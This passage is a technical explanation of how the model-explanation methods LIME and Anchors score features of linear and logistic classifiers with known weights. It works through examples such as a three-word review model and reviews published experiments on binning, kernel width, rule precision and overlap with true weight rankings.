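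LIME's order is wrong by either measure when the values lie near the edges of their bins. With A at 5.1 and B at 4.9, A contributes 5.1 and B contributes 9.8, but LIME still returns 10 and 6.67 because both values are in the same bins as before. If B rises from 4.9 to 5.1, it crosses into the top bin and its score jumps from 6.67 to 20, although its contribution grows by only 0.4. Such jumps may help explain the complaint that LIME sometimes gives very different explanations for similar inputs.

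### How a feature can vanish

Changing the number of bins from four to five gives the following multipliers for the same feature.

| Five bins | −10 to −6 | −6 to −2 | −2 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the bin | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Multiplier | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the middle bin the multiplier is zero, so LIME gives the feature a score of zero whatever its weight. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features and evenly spread training data. For an input near the centre of the data, LIME gave the features clear scores with four bins but scored all ten close to zero with five. The two researchers object that changing the number of bins should not make meaningful features disappear from an explanation.

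The objection is fair in that the score depends on the number of bins, but it is less clear that zero is the wrong score. Suppose the feature has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.1. Its contribution is 0.1, whether measured from zero or from the mean. The score is 0 with five bins and 3.33 with four, so the five-bin explanation is more accurate. At a value of 1.9, the true contribution is 1.9 and the scores are still 0 and 3.33, so both are off by similar amounts. The five-bin explanation is misleading mainly for a reader who takes zero to mean that the model ignores the feature.

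The effect can also occur with an even number of bins. A feature such as income has many low values and a few very high ones. If its quartile bins have means of 1, 2, 5 and 12 and a person is in the third bin, the means of the other bins average (1 + 2 + 12)/3 = 5, so the multiplier is 5 − 5 = 0. Under the default settings, LIME can therefore give a feature a weight near zero whenever the input lies in a bin whose mean is close to the average of the others.

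### Variation between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input generally give different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but their theorem requires impractically many copies, more than 10¹⁶ for ten features with four bins each. The evidence for using 5,000 copies is therefore experimental. In their tests on linear models with 10 and 20 features, the results of 100 runs with 5,000 copies each clustered around the values in the formula.

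Suppose a linear model has ten evenly spread features, each with a weight of 1, and the input lies in the top bin for all of them. Every coefficient should then be 10. If all copies had equal weight, the standard deviation of each coefficient between runs would be roughly 0.4 with 5,000 copies and 4 with 50. An unused feature would scatter around zero by similar amounts. A single run may therefore give an unused feature a nonzero coefficient, despite the proof that such features get zero, and the order of two weakly contributing features may change between runs.

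Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same pattern on text. Over 100 runs on a Yelp review, the scores for a linear model varied widely with 50 copies and much less with 8,000. The three-word model is an exception when LIME explains its log-odds, because the surrogate fits every copy exactly, leaving no error to make the scores vary. Scores for a linear model vary because the surrogate's zeros and ones leave out information, such as the position of a value inside its bin or the changing divisor of normalised TF-IDF values.

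### Kernel width

More copies reduce the scatter, but they don't correct for a badly chosen kernel width. If we apply the default text settings to the three-word model without the earlier simplification, and use many copies, the coefficients for the log-odds are still 3, 2.5 and 2. Those for the probability fall from 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18 to about 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15, and those for the label fall from 0.25 to about 0.003. Copies that keep one or two of the words now have almost all the weight, and they are all labelled positive. Only the empty review has a negative label, and its weight is 0.0003.

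In this example the width changes only the size of the scores, but in other cases it can also change their sign. Mardaoui and Garreau show a case in which the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar change of sign with a nonlinear model on a table of wine data. They recommend large widths for tables because all coefficients shrink to zero as the width gets very small. They regard the default for tables as satisfactory.

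In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that the width could hide a feature even in a linear model. They studied a modified LIME that weights each copy by its actual distance from the input, whereas the default version bases the weight on the number of features that have left their bins. They explained the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that it ignores. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a score of about 11.4 and x₂ a score of about −4.1, although their weights are the same size. At a width of 0.53, the score of x₂ was about zero, while that of x₁ remained clearly non-zero.

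The cause is similar to the one that makes LIME report zero for a feature in the middle of five bins. Weighting by distance moves the weighted average of the copies towards the input, and a narrower kernel moves it further. At one width, the average for x₂ falls exactly in the middle of the input's bin. The copies inside the bin then have the same average value as those outside it, so the difference that LIME multiplies by the weight is zero. In the default version, the kernel width cannot make LIME report zero for a feature of a linear model, because it cancels out of the bin formula, but the choice of bins still can.

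## What Anchors reports for a linear or logistic model

Anchors returns a rule without scores, so its output can't be compared numerically with the weights. We can still work out which rules it should return for a linear text classifier. Among the shortest rules that pass its test, there is always one made up of the words with the largest weight times rarity. But other rules of the same length often pass too, especially when the classifier is confident, and Anchors then does little to favor the rule with the largest weights.

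### Rules, precision and coverage

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that the input satisfies and that is sufficient, with high probability, for the classifier's label. They measure this probability by the rule's precision:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

Here x is the input, z is a randomly altered copy of it, and f gives the label. A rule A is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. For text, a rule lists words that must stay in the document. For a table, it lists features that must keep their category or stay within a range.

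Coverage is how often the rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues measure it as the share of altered copies that satisfy the rule, while Lopardo and colleagues use the share of documents in a corpus. In their restaurant review example, the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine" has a coverage of 0.12 because 12% of the reviews contain all four words. Adding a condition to a rule can lower its coverage but not raise it.

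Precision depends on how the program makes the altered copies. For text, the official program replaces words with a fixed placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues prove that its procedure amounts to replacing each word outside the rule independently with probability 1/2. A TF-IDF classifier ignores the placeholder if the corpus used to fit it never contained that token, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. The program treats each occurrence of a word separately, so if "very" occurs twice, a copy may lose one "very" and keep the other, whereas LIME deletes either all occurrences of a word or none.

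Other ways of replacing words make a known-weight test harder to interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues describe substituting similar words of the same part of speech. Alibi's *Anchors*, the manual page for the method in the open-source library Alibi, also describes substitutes drawn from a language model. If "tasty" replaces "delicious", a rule's precision depends partly on the classifier's weight for "tasty", a word that was not in the review.

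### Growing a rule

A review of 20 words has more than a million possible rules, so Anchors does not try them all. The simplest form of the search works as follows.

1. It starts with the empty rule, which every altered copy satisfies.
2. It forms candidates by adding one condition to the current rule.
3. It estimates each candidate's precision from altered copies that satisfy it, and keeps the most precise candidate.
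4. It returns this rule if its precision is at least 0.95, and otherwise goes back to step 2.

Step 3 could waste many classifier calls on poor candidate rules, so Ribeiro and colleagues use KL-LUCB, an algorithm for bandit problems, which resemble finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each altered copy is a play that wins if the label stays the same. At every step, the algorithm picks the rule with the highest estimated precision and, from the remaining rules, the one with the highest upper confidence bound. It draws one more copy for each. It stops when the second rule's upper bound exceeds the first rule's lower bound by no more than a set tolerance. The program then draws more copies for the first rule until the confidence interval for its precision lies entirely above or below 0.95.

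Ribeiro and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1. In any round, Anchors can therefore select a word whose rule has a precision of 0.90 over one whose rule has a precision of 0.98, which already weakens the relationship between the anchor and the weights.

A search that keeps only one candidate per round cannot undo a bad choice. Ribeiro and colleagues use beam search, keeping ten candidates per round in their experiments, and return the passing rule with the highest coverage. By default, Alibi's text version keeps one candidate and stops at the first passing rule, according to Seldon's reference page, *anchor text*. Lopardo and colleagues report that the official program minimises the rule's length by default, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to have high coverage.

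### Three equally good answers

The three-word model has a constant of −1 and weights of 3, 2.5 and 2 for "delicious", "friendly" and "cheap". For the review with all three words, the coin tosses make the eight possible versions equally likely. The model classifies only the version with none of the words as negative, so the empty rule has a precision of 7/8, or 0.875, and fails.

Any one word is a smallest sufficient set here, so the rules {delicious}, {friendly} and {cheap} all have a precision of 1 and are equally valid anchors despite their different weights. Each rule applies to half of the altered copies, so coverage does not distinguish between them. If we measured coverage in a corpus instead, the rule with the most common word would have the highest coverage, whatever that word's weight.

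Drawing more copies would not help either. Anchors uses only the labels, and a model with the weights in reverse order (2, 2.5 and 3) would label all eight versions the same way. In both models, the label depends only on whether the review contains at least one of the three words. When LIME explains the label, it gives the three words equal scores. Anchors returns only one of them, so a reader who sees only {cheap} may conclude that "cheap" mattered most.

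Whether the anchor reflects the weights depends on how close the prediction is to the decision boundary. We can move the same review closer to the boundary by lowering the model's constant without changing the weights.

| Constant | Probability of "positive" | Precision of the empty rule | Shortest passing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.998 | 7/8 | any one word |
| −4 | 0.971 | 1/2 | any two words |
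| −5.2 | 0.909 | 1/4 | "delicious" and "friendly" |
| −6 | 0.818 | 1/8 | all three words |

We can infer something about the order of the weights from the anchor only at −5.2. "Delicious" and "friendly" together bring the log-odds to 0.3, while either of them with "cheap" leaves the log-odds below zero. At −6 the log-odds exceed zero only with all three words, so the anchor lists them all and again doesn't show which has the largest weight.

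Ribeiro and colleagues give a real-data example of a rule near the boundary. A model predicted with a probability of 0.57 that a man earned more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor had to include nine of his twelve recorded features. They concede that such a rule gives little insight beyond showing that the prediction was close, and that LIME may be preferable there.

At the other extreme, the empty rule may pass. Suppose a review contains five words with weights of at least 2, and the constant is still −1. A version is negative only if it loses all five words, so the empty rule has a precision of 31/32, or 0.969. Alibi's manual says an empty anchor means that the prediction needs no particular features. This is true of the label under random deletion, but all five words have large weights and contributions.

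Anchors on text also cannot report that a word is missing. For a review with none of the three words, the smallest sufficient set contains all three features. But the program only deletes words, so every altered copy stays negative and the empty rule has a precision of 1.

### A formula for the precision

For longer documents we cannot list every version. To see which rules Anchors should prefer in these cases, Lopardo and colleagues analyse an idealised search that examines every non-empty rule. The search keeps the rules with a precision of at least 0.95, narrows these to the shortest, and then picks the most precise, breaking any ties at random.

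Their classifier is linear in plain TF-IDF values, without normalisation. Let wⱼ be the weight of word j, vⱼ its rarity factor, mⱼ the number of times it occurs in the document, and aⱼ the number of those occurrences that the rule holds fixed. An occurrence that the rule holds always adds wⱼvⱼ to the log-odds. Any other occurrence adds wⱼvⱼ half the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds ½wⱼvⱼ on average, with a variance of ¼wⱼ²vⱼ². The log-odds of an altered copy therefore have

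mean = w₀ + ½ Σ wⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)

variance = ¼ Σ wⱼ²vⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)

A sum of many independent terms is roughly normally distributed. Since a copy is positive when its log-odds are above zero, the precision of a rule for a positive prediction is approximately

Φ( mean / √variance )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The proof requires that no word in the document has a weight of zero and that the rule holds at most half of the document.

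The guarantee on the error is weak. Even if all words have the same product of weight and rarity and occur equally often, the error bound is 7.15/√d for a document with d distinct words, so a document would need more than 20,000 distinct words to guarantee an error below 0.05. The approximation is much more accurate than the bound guarantees in simulations by Lopardo and colleagues, even for short documents, and it is fairly accurate on the three-word model.

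| Rule | Exact precision | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| "delicious" | 1 | 0.996 |
| "friendly" | 1 | 0.987 |
| "cheap" | 1 | 0.973 |

### Largest weight times rarity first

Lopardo and colleagues use this approximation to derive which words enter the anchor. If the idealised search uses the approximate precision, it picks only words that favour the predicted class. It first adds occurrences of the word with the highest product of weight and rarity, then those of the next-highest word, until the rule passes.

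The result requires the constant w₀ to be greater than −γ/2, where γ is the log-odds of the original document. This keeps the average altered copy on the predicted side of the boundary. Holding a word with a large weight then helps by raising the average log-odds and reducing their spread. In the three-word model, the constant must be above −2.5. For normalised TF-IDF values, Lopardo and colleagues obtain the result only when the constant is zero, though they conjecture that it holds more widely.

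The number of times a word occurs does not affect its place in this order. Suppose weight times rarity is 3 for a word that occurs once and 2 for a word that occurs four times. The words contribute 3 and 8 to the log-odds, so LIME should rank the repeated word higher. Anchors should add the other word first, because its rule fixes one occurrence at a time and each occurrence of the repeated word adds only 2. A tester who ranked words by total contribution would wrongly count this anchor as a mistake.

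The theorem's normal approximation can also give different precisions to rules that are exactly tied. The three-word model with a constant of −1 meets all the theorem's conditions, and the idealised search would choose "delicious" because it has the highest approximate precision, 0.996. With the exact precisions, the same search would choose each of the three words a third of the time. A normal approximation can't be expected to be accurate with only three words, but a similar problem can arise in a long review with a confident prediction. The precisions of many rules may then be so close to 1 that no practical number of samples could separate them.

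### Where the program departs from the ideal

The official program does not examine every rule or look for the most precise of the shortest passing rules. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a shorter companion paper, states that the program "is not designed to output the best anchor". When a prediction is easy, several rules of the same length pass, and the program in effect picks one at random. This causes part of the measured mismatch between anchors and the words with the largest weights.

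To see how much the shortcuts matter, Lopardo and colleagues compared the program with an exhaustive search that used estimated precision. They measured agreement by dividing the number of words two anchors share by the number that appear in either. For a logistic regression, agreement averaged 0.90 on restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, and 0.71 on Yelp reviews, which average 133. For a simple rule based on the presence of words, it averaged 1.00 on both datasets. The exhaustive search would not be a practical replacement because the Yelp experiment took more than 24 hours.

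The program can also include a word that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times on a logistic regression that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, and "indie" appeared in four anchors. They attribute this to the approximate search. The idealised search with exact precision provably never includes such a word, because dropping it leaves the precision unchanged and makes the rule shorter. Including "indie" was rare, but it is a clear error by every measure of importance, unlike choosing "cheap" over "delicious".

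They also checked the predicted order by lowering the constant of trained logistic regressions step by step, much as in the three-word example. As the predictions became harder, the anchors grew longer, adding words in order of weight times rarity.

### How a repeated word disappears

Some omissions result from the definition of precision itself. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". We can write the same classifier as a logistic regression on the presence of the words, for instance with a constant of −3 and a weight of 2 for each. For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words.

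Suppose that "very" occurs several times and "good" once. If the rule contains only "good", an altered copy is positive as long as the coin tosses leave at least one "very" in place.

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "very", "good" |
| 3 | 0.875 | "very", "good" |
| 4 | 0.938 | "very", "good" |
| 5 | 0.969 | "good" |

Once "very" occurs five times, Anchors leaves it out of the explanation, although the classifier still requires it and its weight is the same. Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this with the official program, where "very" disappeared from the explanation in most of 100 runs when its count rose from four to five. The cutoff comes from the threshold of 0.95; at 0.99, "very" would stay until its seventh occurrence.

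The anchor {good} is correct under Anchors' definition, because nearly all altered copies of this review keep at least one "very". It misleads a reader who applies the rule to other reviews, as the idea of coverage suggests they can. A new review that contains "good" but not "very" satisfies the rule, but the classifier labels it negative. LIME would not miss "very" in this way, because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

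On tabular data, the rules have been more accurate on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data about income, reoffending and loans, and simulated a user who predicts the model's label for any test case that satisfies an anchor. The predictions were correct 95.6%, 95.8% and 99.7% of the time, and the average anchor applied to 10.7%, 6.8% and 28.6% of the test cases. A simulated user who applied LIME's linear explanations to every test case was correct about 77% to 81% of the time. Like the 97% for the restaurant review, these figures don't show which features the classifier used.

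### A yardstick for rules

A fair test should check whether a rule is precise enough and whether a shorter one would also have been. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show how to check both from the weights when every feature is either 0 or 1. A δ-sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values keep the label the same with probability at least δ, if every other feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With δ = 0.95, this is nearly the definition of an anchor.

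They give each feature a score. For a positive prediction, the score is

wᵢ(2xᵢ − 1)

and for a negative prediction it has the opposite sign. A feature with a positive weight thus helps a positive prediction if it is present and hurts it if it is absent. The score is exactly twice wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), so for a positive prediction it ranks features by their contribution from the mean, with a mean of one half.

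Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the k features with the highest scores have the highest probability of preserving the label among all sets of k features. Adding features in order of score until the probability reaches δ therefore gives a smallest sufficient set.

The paper illustrates this with a model that has weights of 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and predicts 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the sum is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the prediction is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

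| Features held fixed | Probability of the same label |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 3 | 7/8 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 |

At a precision threshold of 0.95, Anchors returns features 1, 3 and 4. The best pair is 1 and 3, and the next best, 1 and 4, has a precision of only 5/8. Feature 3 has a value of 0, so it contributes nothing when contributions are measured from zero. It comes second here because setting it to 1 would subtract 3 from the sum.

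The same theorem applies to Anchors on text. We can treat each occurrence of a word as a feature that is 1 in the original document and that a coin toss may set to 0. The feature's weight is then the word's weight times its rarity factor. For plain TF-IDF values and a positive prediction, no rule of k occurrences is therefore more precise than the one that holds the k occurrences with the largest weight times rarity, though other rules of the same length may be just as precise. This confirms the order that Lopardo and colleagues found, and the proof needs neither a normal approximation nor a restriction on the constant.

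To score an anchor, a tester first uses the ranking to find the smallest number of words that can reach a precision of 0.95. The anchor is correct if it has that many words and its own precision is at least 0.95. In the three-word model with a constant of −1, all three one-word anchors are correct. With a constant of −5.2, the only correct anchor is "delicious" and "friendly" together.

### The cost of finding small sets

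Computing the exact probability that the label stays the same is intractable in general, even for a linear model, so Subercaseaux and colleagues estimate it from random samples. Their algorithm ranks the features by score and uses a binary search to find how many to include. It compares the estimates with a threshold drawn at random from a small interval around δ, because a fixed δ might be too close to one of the true probabilities for sampling to tell them apart. The algorithm returns a smallest set for some threshold within that interval. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe linear models as the first class with such a guarantee.

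Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee already requires heavy computation for 500 features, an interval of 0.1 either side of δ and a failure probability of 0.01. With those values, their formula gives more than 100 million samples for each step of the binary search. A tester who only wants to check one anchor can estimate its precision to within 0.01 with 95% confidence from about 18,000 samples.

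The length of the smallest set can change sharply with the threshold. In another of their examples, one feature has a weight of 1,000, 999 others have a weight of 1 each, and the prediction is 1 if the sum reaches 1,250. When all features are 1, the feature with the large weight alone preserves the label with a probability above 0.999999. Preserving it with certainty takes 251 features. An anchor much shorter than the set that logically guarantees the label can therefore be a good result, because Anchors only requires the label to be preserved with high probability.

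### When some values are more common than others

The ranking by score depends on every feature being equally likely to be 0 or 1. But on tabular data, Anchors draws values for the features outside the rule from real data, where some values are much more common than others. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that their argument for choosing features does not hold when the probabilities differ.

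For example, suppose a model has two binary features, a and c, and its log-odds are −4 + 3a + 2c, so it predicts a positive label only when both are 1. Feature a is 1 in 99% of cases and c in 10%, independently of each other, and both are 1 in the input being explained. A rule that fixes a at 1 has a precision of only 0.10, because c is usually 0. A rule that fixes c at 1 has a precision of 0.99, which meets the threshold. The correct one-condition anchor is therefore c. It has the smaller weight, but its contribution measured from the mean is larger, at 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 compared with 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for a.

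For continuous features, there may be no rule that passes. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a rule that matches the input exactly always qualifies, but when the program cuts numbers into ranges, a rule can fix only the range. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 in four bins and the log-odds are x − 3. An input of 4 is classified as positive and falls in the bin from 0 to 5, but only 40% of the values in that bin are above 3, so even the most specific rule has a precision of 0.4. When no rule passes, according to Alibi, the program returns the failing rule with the highest coverage, so a tester has to check the reported precision before treating the output as an anchor.

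## LIME and Anchors compared on text classifiers with known weights

On logistic regressions that classify reviews, LIME nearly always finds the words that contribute most to the output, while Anchors often returns other words. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gives full credit to only one anchor even though a confident prediction can have several valid ones. Anchors does better when testers measure how well someone can predict the classifier's labels from an explanation.

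### Finding the words a sparse model uses

The earliest of these tests compared LIME with simpler methods, since Anchors did not exist yet. Ribeiro and colleagues took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and split each collection into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. On each collection they trained a logistic regression and a decision tree, both limited to using at most ten words of any review. The words a model used in a review are the gold set for that review. An explanation's recall is the share of the gold set that it names, so an explanation that names six of eight gold words has a recall of 75%.

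Each method could select up to ten words. One comparison method, Parzen, approximates the classifier across the whole dataset and picks the words to which the approximate probability is most sensitive. A greedy method removes the words that contribute most to the predicted class until the prediction changes or it has removed ten words. The last method picks ten words at random.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both collections. Parzen's was low overall, which Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many features. The greedy method did about as well as Parzen on the logistic regressions but much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

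Recall penalises any method that stops early. When the constant in the three-word model is lowered to −5.2, the full review has log-odds of 2.3. Removing "delicious" lowers the log-odds to −0.7 and flips the label, so the greedy method stops there. It has found the word with the largest weight, but its recall is one third. Anchors would have the same problem, since a one-word anchor has a recall of at most one eighth when the gold set has eight words.

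The measure is lenient for LIME because it ignores how LIME ranks the words and doesn't penalise extra ones. If the classifier uses four words of a review, LIME's ten words can include six wrong ones and still score 100%. This leniency doesn't explain a score above 90%, because ten words picked at random from a review with 50 distinct words would include only 20% of the gold set on average. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can separate the words a classifier uses from those it ignores, at least with 15,000 copies per explanation and settings tuned by cross-validation, but it doesn't show whether LIME ranks the used words correctly.

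### Comparing lists of equal length

Lopardo and Garreau compared the words chosen by LIME and Anchors with a ranking computed from the classifier's known weights. They used logistic regressions on TF-IDF values for three collections of reviews, Restaurants, Yelp and IMDB (film reviews), and explained only positive predictions. For each review, they ranked the words by contribution, which is the weight times the TF-IDF value. They then ran Anchors and compared the anchor with the same number of words from the top of the ranking. They cut LIME's list to that length too, so if the anchor had two words, they compared LIME's top two with the ranking's top two.

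The score for each comparison is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the true top three words are "delicious", "friendly" and "cheap", and a method returns "delicious", "friendly" and "menu". The lists share two words out of four different words in total, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no words in common score 0. The overlap index is the average similarity over all test reviews.

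| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap index, LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overlap index, Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Computing time in seconds, LIME | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Computing time in seconds, Anchors | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME's scores are what its text formula predicts, because for a linear model its coefficients are roughly proportional to the words' contributions. The answer key therefore ranks words by the quantity that LIME estimates. A high score was still not guaranteed, because LIME estimates the ranking from randomly altered copies of each review, about 1,000 per review in this experiment. But the key suits LIME much better than it suits Anchors, which does not rank words by contribution.

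The running times differ because LIME uses a fixed number of copies, whereas Anchors has more candidate rules to compare in a longer review. On IMDB, Anchors took 34 seconds on average with a spread of 165 seconds, so a few reviews must have taken many minutes. In the paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the search can occasionally need a very large number of samples to separate two candidate rules. They suggest widening the tolerance or capping the number of samples.

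### Mostly all or nothing

Lopardo and Garreau also give a spread for each overlap index, presumably the standard deviation across reviews. For LIME on Yelp, the mean is 0.95 and the spread is 0.22. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean is √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.22, and it occurs only when every score is 0 or 1. LIME therefore seems to have matched the answer key completely on about 95% of the Yelp reviews and missed it completely on the rest. The Anchors scores on Yelp were nearly as polarised, with a spread of 0.43 against a possible maximum of 0.45.

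Most of the anchors probably had only one word, since lists of several words would usually produce many partial matches. If so, the index mainly measures how often each method identifies the most important word, and LIME's 0.95 is weaker evidence about the second and third words than it appears to be.

A one-word anchor scores zero on the overlap index whether it names the second most important word or a word that the classifier ignores, so the index cannot distinguish a valid alternative from an error. In the three-word model with a constant of −1, any of the three words is a correct anchor. A program that picked each of them equally often would make no mistakes by Anchors' definition but would have an overlap index of only 0.33.

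Anchors still performed much better than random selection. Its index on Yelp was 0.29, while a word drawn at random from a review with 80 distinct words would be the top word one time in 80, or 0.0125.

The index's definition also doesn't specify whether a word with a large negative contribution counts as important. If it does, Anchors scores even lower, because a good anchor for a positive prediction contains only words that make that prediction more likely.

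### Two models with weights set by hand

Lopardo and Garreau also chose the weights of two logistic regressions themselves and ran both methods 100 times on the same review.

In one model, "good" has a weight of 5, "love" has a weight of −1 and all other words have zero weight. LIME gave non-zero scores to "good" and "love" and negligible scores to everything else. Anchors returned only "good".

In the other model, "good" has a weight of 10 and the remaining words have random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. LIME gave "good" a high score and the other words low ones, and Anchors again returned only "good". The other words all change the log-odds, and they decide the label whenever "good" is missing, so Lopardo and Garreau overstate the case for this model when they describe "good" as the only word that influences the decision.

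The two researchers conclude that LIME captures more information than Anchors even when the methods agree on the most important word. This is fair, but their index would not show the difference. Both methods put "good" first and the anchor contains only that word, so both would score 1.

A related example in the same paper shows that Anchors can give the same explanation for classifiers with different rules. One classifier labels a review positive only if it contains "good". The other also does so if the review contains both "not" and "bad". This second rule can be written as a logistic regression with a constant of −3 and weights of 4 for "good" and 2 each for "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, Anchors returned {good} for both classifiers. LIME gave "not" and "bad" clear positive scores only for the classifier that uses them.

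### Did LIME explain probabilities or labels?

Anchors works only with labels, but LIME can explain either labels or probabilities, and the choice affects the comparison. In the three-word model with a constant of −1, LIME ranks the words correctly when it explains the probability, but the three words tie when it explains the label. With labels, LIME would therefore find the top word only a third of the time, no more often than Anchors.

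In Lopardo and Garreau's formulas, LIME fits its surrogate to the classifier's label, which is 0 or 1, but their results are more consistent with fitting the probability. The paper doesn't give a constant for the model with weights of 5 for "good" and −1 for "love". If the constant is zero, and "love" doesn't have a far larger TF-IDF value than "good", a copy is positive exactly when it keeps "good". A LIME explanation of the label would then score "good" at about 1 and "love" at about 0.

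But LIME gave "love" a non-zero score. This model's chart also has a scale that stops short of 1, while the scale for the classifier that only checks for "good" extends to 1. We would expect both if LIME was explaining probabilities, although a different constant could change the argument.

If that is right, LIME had more information about each altered copy than Anchors did. Removing a word from a confidently classified text can lower the predicted probability, but it usually leaves the label unchanged. Some of LIME's lead would then come from explaining probabilities instead of labels, rather than from how it fits a surrogate. Running LIME on labels as well would show how much of the lead comes from this difference.

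### Why confidence lowers the overlap

A later experiment gives more detail on Anchors' low scores. Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the same three collections, with test accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran Anchors ten times on each review classified as positive and measured the Jaccard similarity between the anchor and the same number of top words. They repeated the calculation for reviews the classifier was less sure about.

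| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

They ranked the words by weight times rarity, leaving out how often each word occurs in the review. Their theorem predicts that Anchors will add words in this order, so the ranking suits Anchors better than a ranking by contribution would. The scores for all positive predictions are higher than in the comparison with LIME by 0.02 on Restaurants, 0.06 on Yelp and 0.10 on IMDB. The two experiments were separate, so these differences are only a rough guide to the effect of the ranking. The differences are small compared with the gap between Anchors and LIME, which is 0.66 on Yelp.

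The classifier's confidence matters much more. Lopardo and colleagues explain that a confident prediction changes only if the review loses many words. Many short rules therefore pass the precision test, and Anchors in effect picks one at random. When the prediction is less confident, fewer rules pass, and they must include the words with the largest product of weight and rarity.

The three-word model shows the same effect. Suppose that Anchors always returns one of the shortest passing rules and picks evenly among them.

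| Constant | Probability of "positive" | Shortest passing rules | Average overlap with the top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.998 | any one word | 0.33 |
| −4 | 0.971 | any two words | 0.56 |
| −5.2 | 0.909 | "delicious" and "friendly" | 1 |
| −6 | 0.818 | all three words | 1 |

At a constant of −4, the correct top two are "delicious" and "friendly". That pair scores 1. The other two pairs each share one word with it and score 1/3, so the average is 0.56. Anchors works equally well in all four rows and the weights never change, so the overlap rises only because fewer rules are valid.

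The perfect score in the last row, however, is automatic, because the anchor contains every word in the review. Longer anchors also overlap more by chance. In a review with 11 distinct words, one random word has an expected overlap of 0.09 with the top word, and five random words have an expected overlap of 0.31 with the top five. Since less confident predictions need longer anchors, chance overlap may account for part of the rise on Restaurants, where reviews average 11 words. It cannot explain the rise from 0.35 to 0.80 on Yelp, because the expected overlap for five random words in a review with 80 distinct words is only about 0.04.

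Lopardo and colleagues write that these results confirm their theorem. The figures for uncertain predictions on Restaurants and Yelp support it well, but the figures for all reviews support it only when combined with the explanation about ties. On IMDB, a considerable mismatch remains even for predictions with a probability below 0.75. One reason may be that the search accepts slightly less precise rules.

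### Predicting the classifier's labels

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced Anchors, they compared it with LIME by asking whether someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the classifier will do with new inputs. Precision is the share of those predictions that are correct, and coverage is the share of inputs for which the person makes a prediction. This test doesn't use the classifier's weights, so it works for any classifier.

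One simulated user followed an anchor where it applied, and another used LIME on every test case. The researchers also included a more cautious LIME user, who predicted only when the explanation gave a probability above a threshold. They set this threshold so that the user's average precision matched that of Anchors. The results for logistic regression, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Precision, Anchors | Precision, LIME on every case | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with threshold |
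|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Reoffending | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Loans | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |

Anchors has much higher precision than LIME applied to every case, but its users make far fewer predictions. For 1,000 people in the income data, a user with an average anchor would make roughly 102 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, with no prediction for the remaining 893. A user applying LIME to everyone would make about 810 correct predictions and 190 wrong ones. Which method is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be.

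At equal precision, LIME covered at least twice as many cases as Anchors on two of the three datasets, and fewer than half as many on the third. Ribeiro and colleagues note that real users could not get these results, because the thresholds came from the test data and ranged from 67% to 91%. So Anchors' advantage on these logistic regressions was mainly that users can tell from each rule when it applies.

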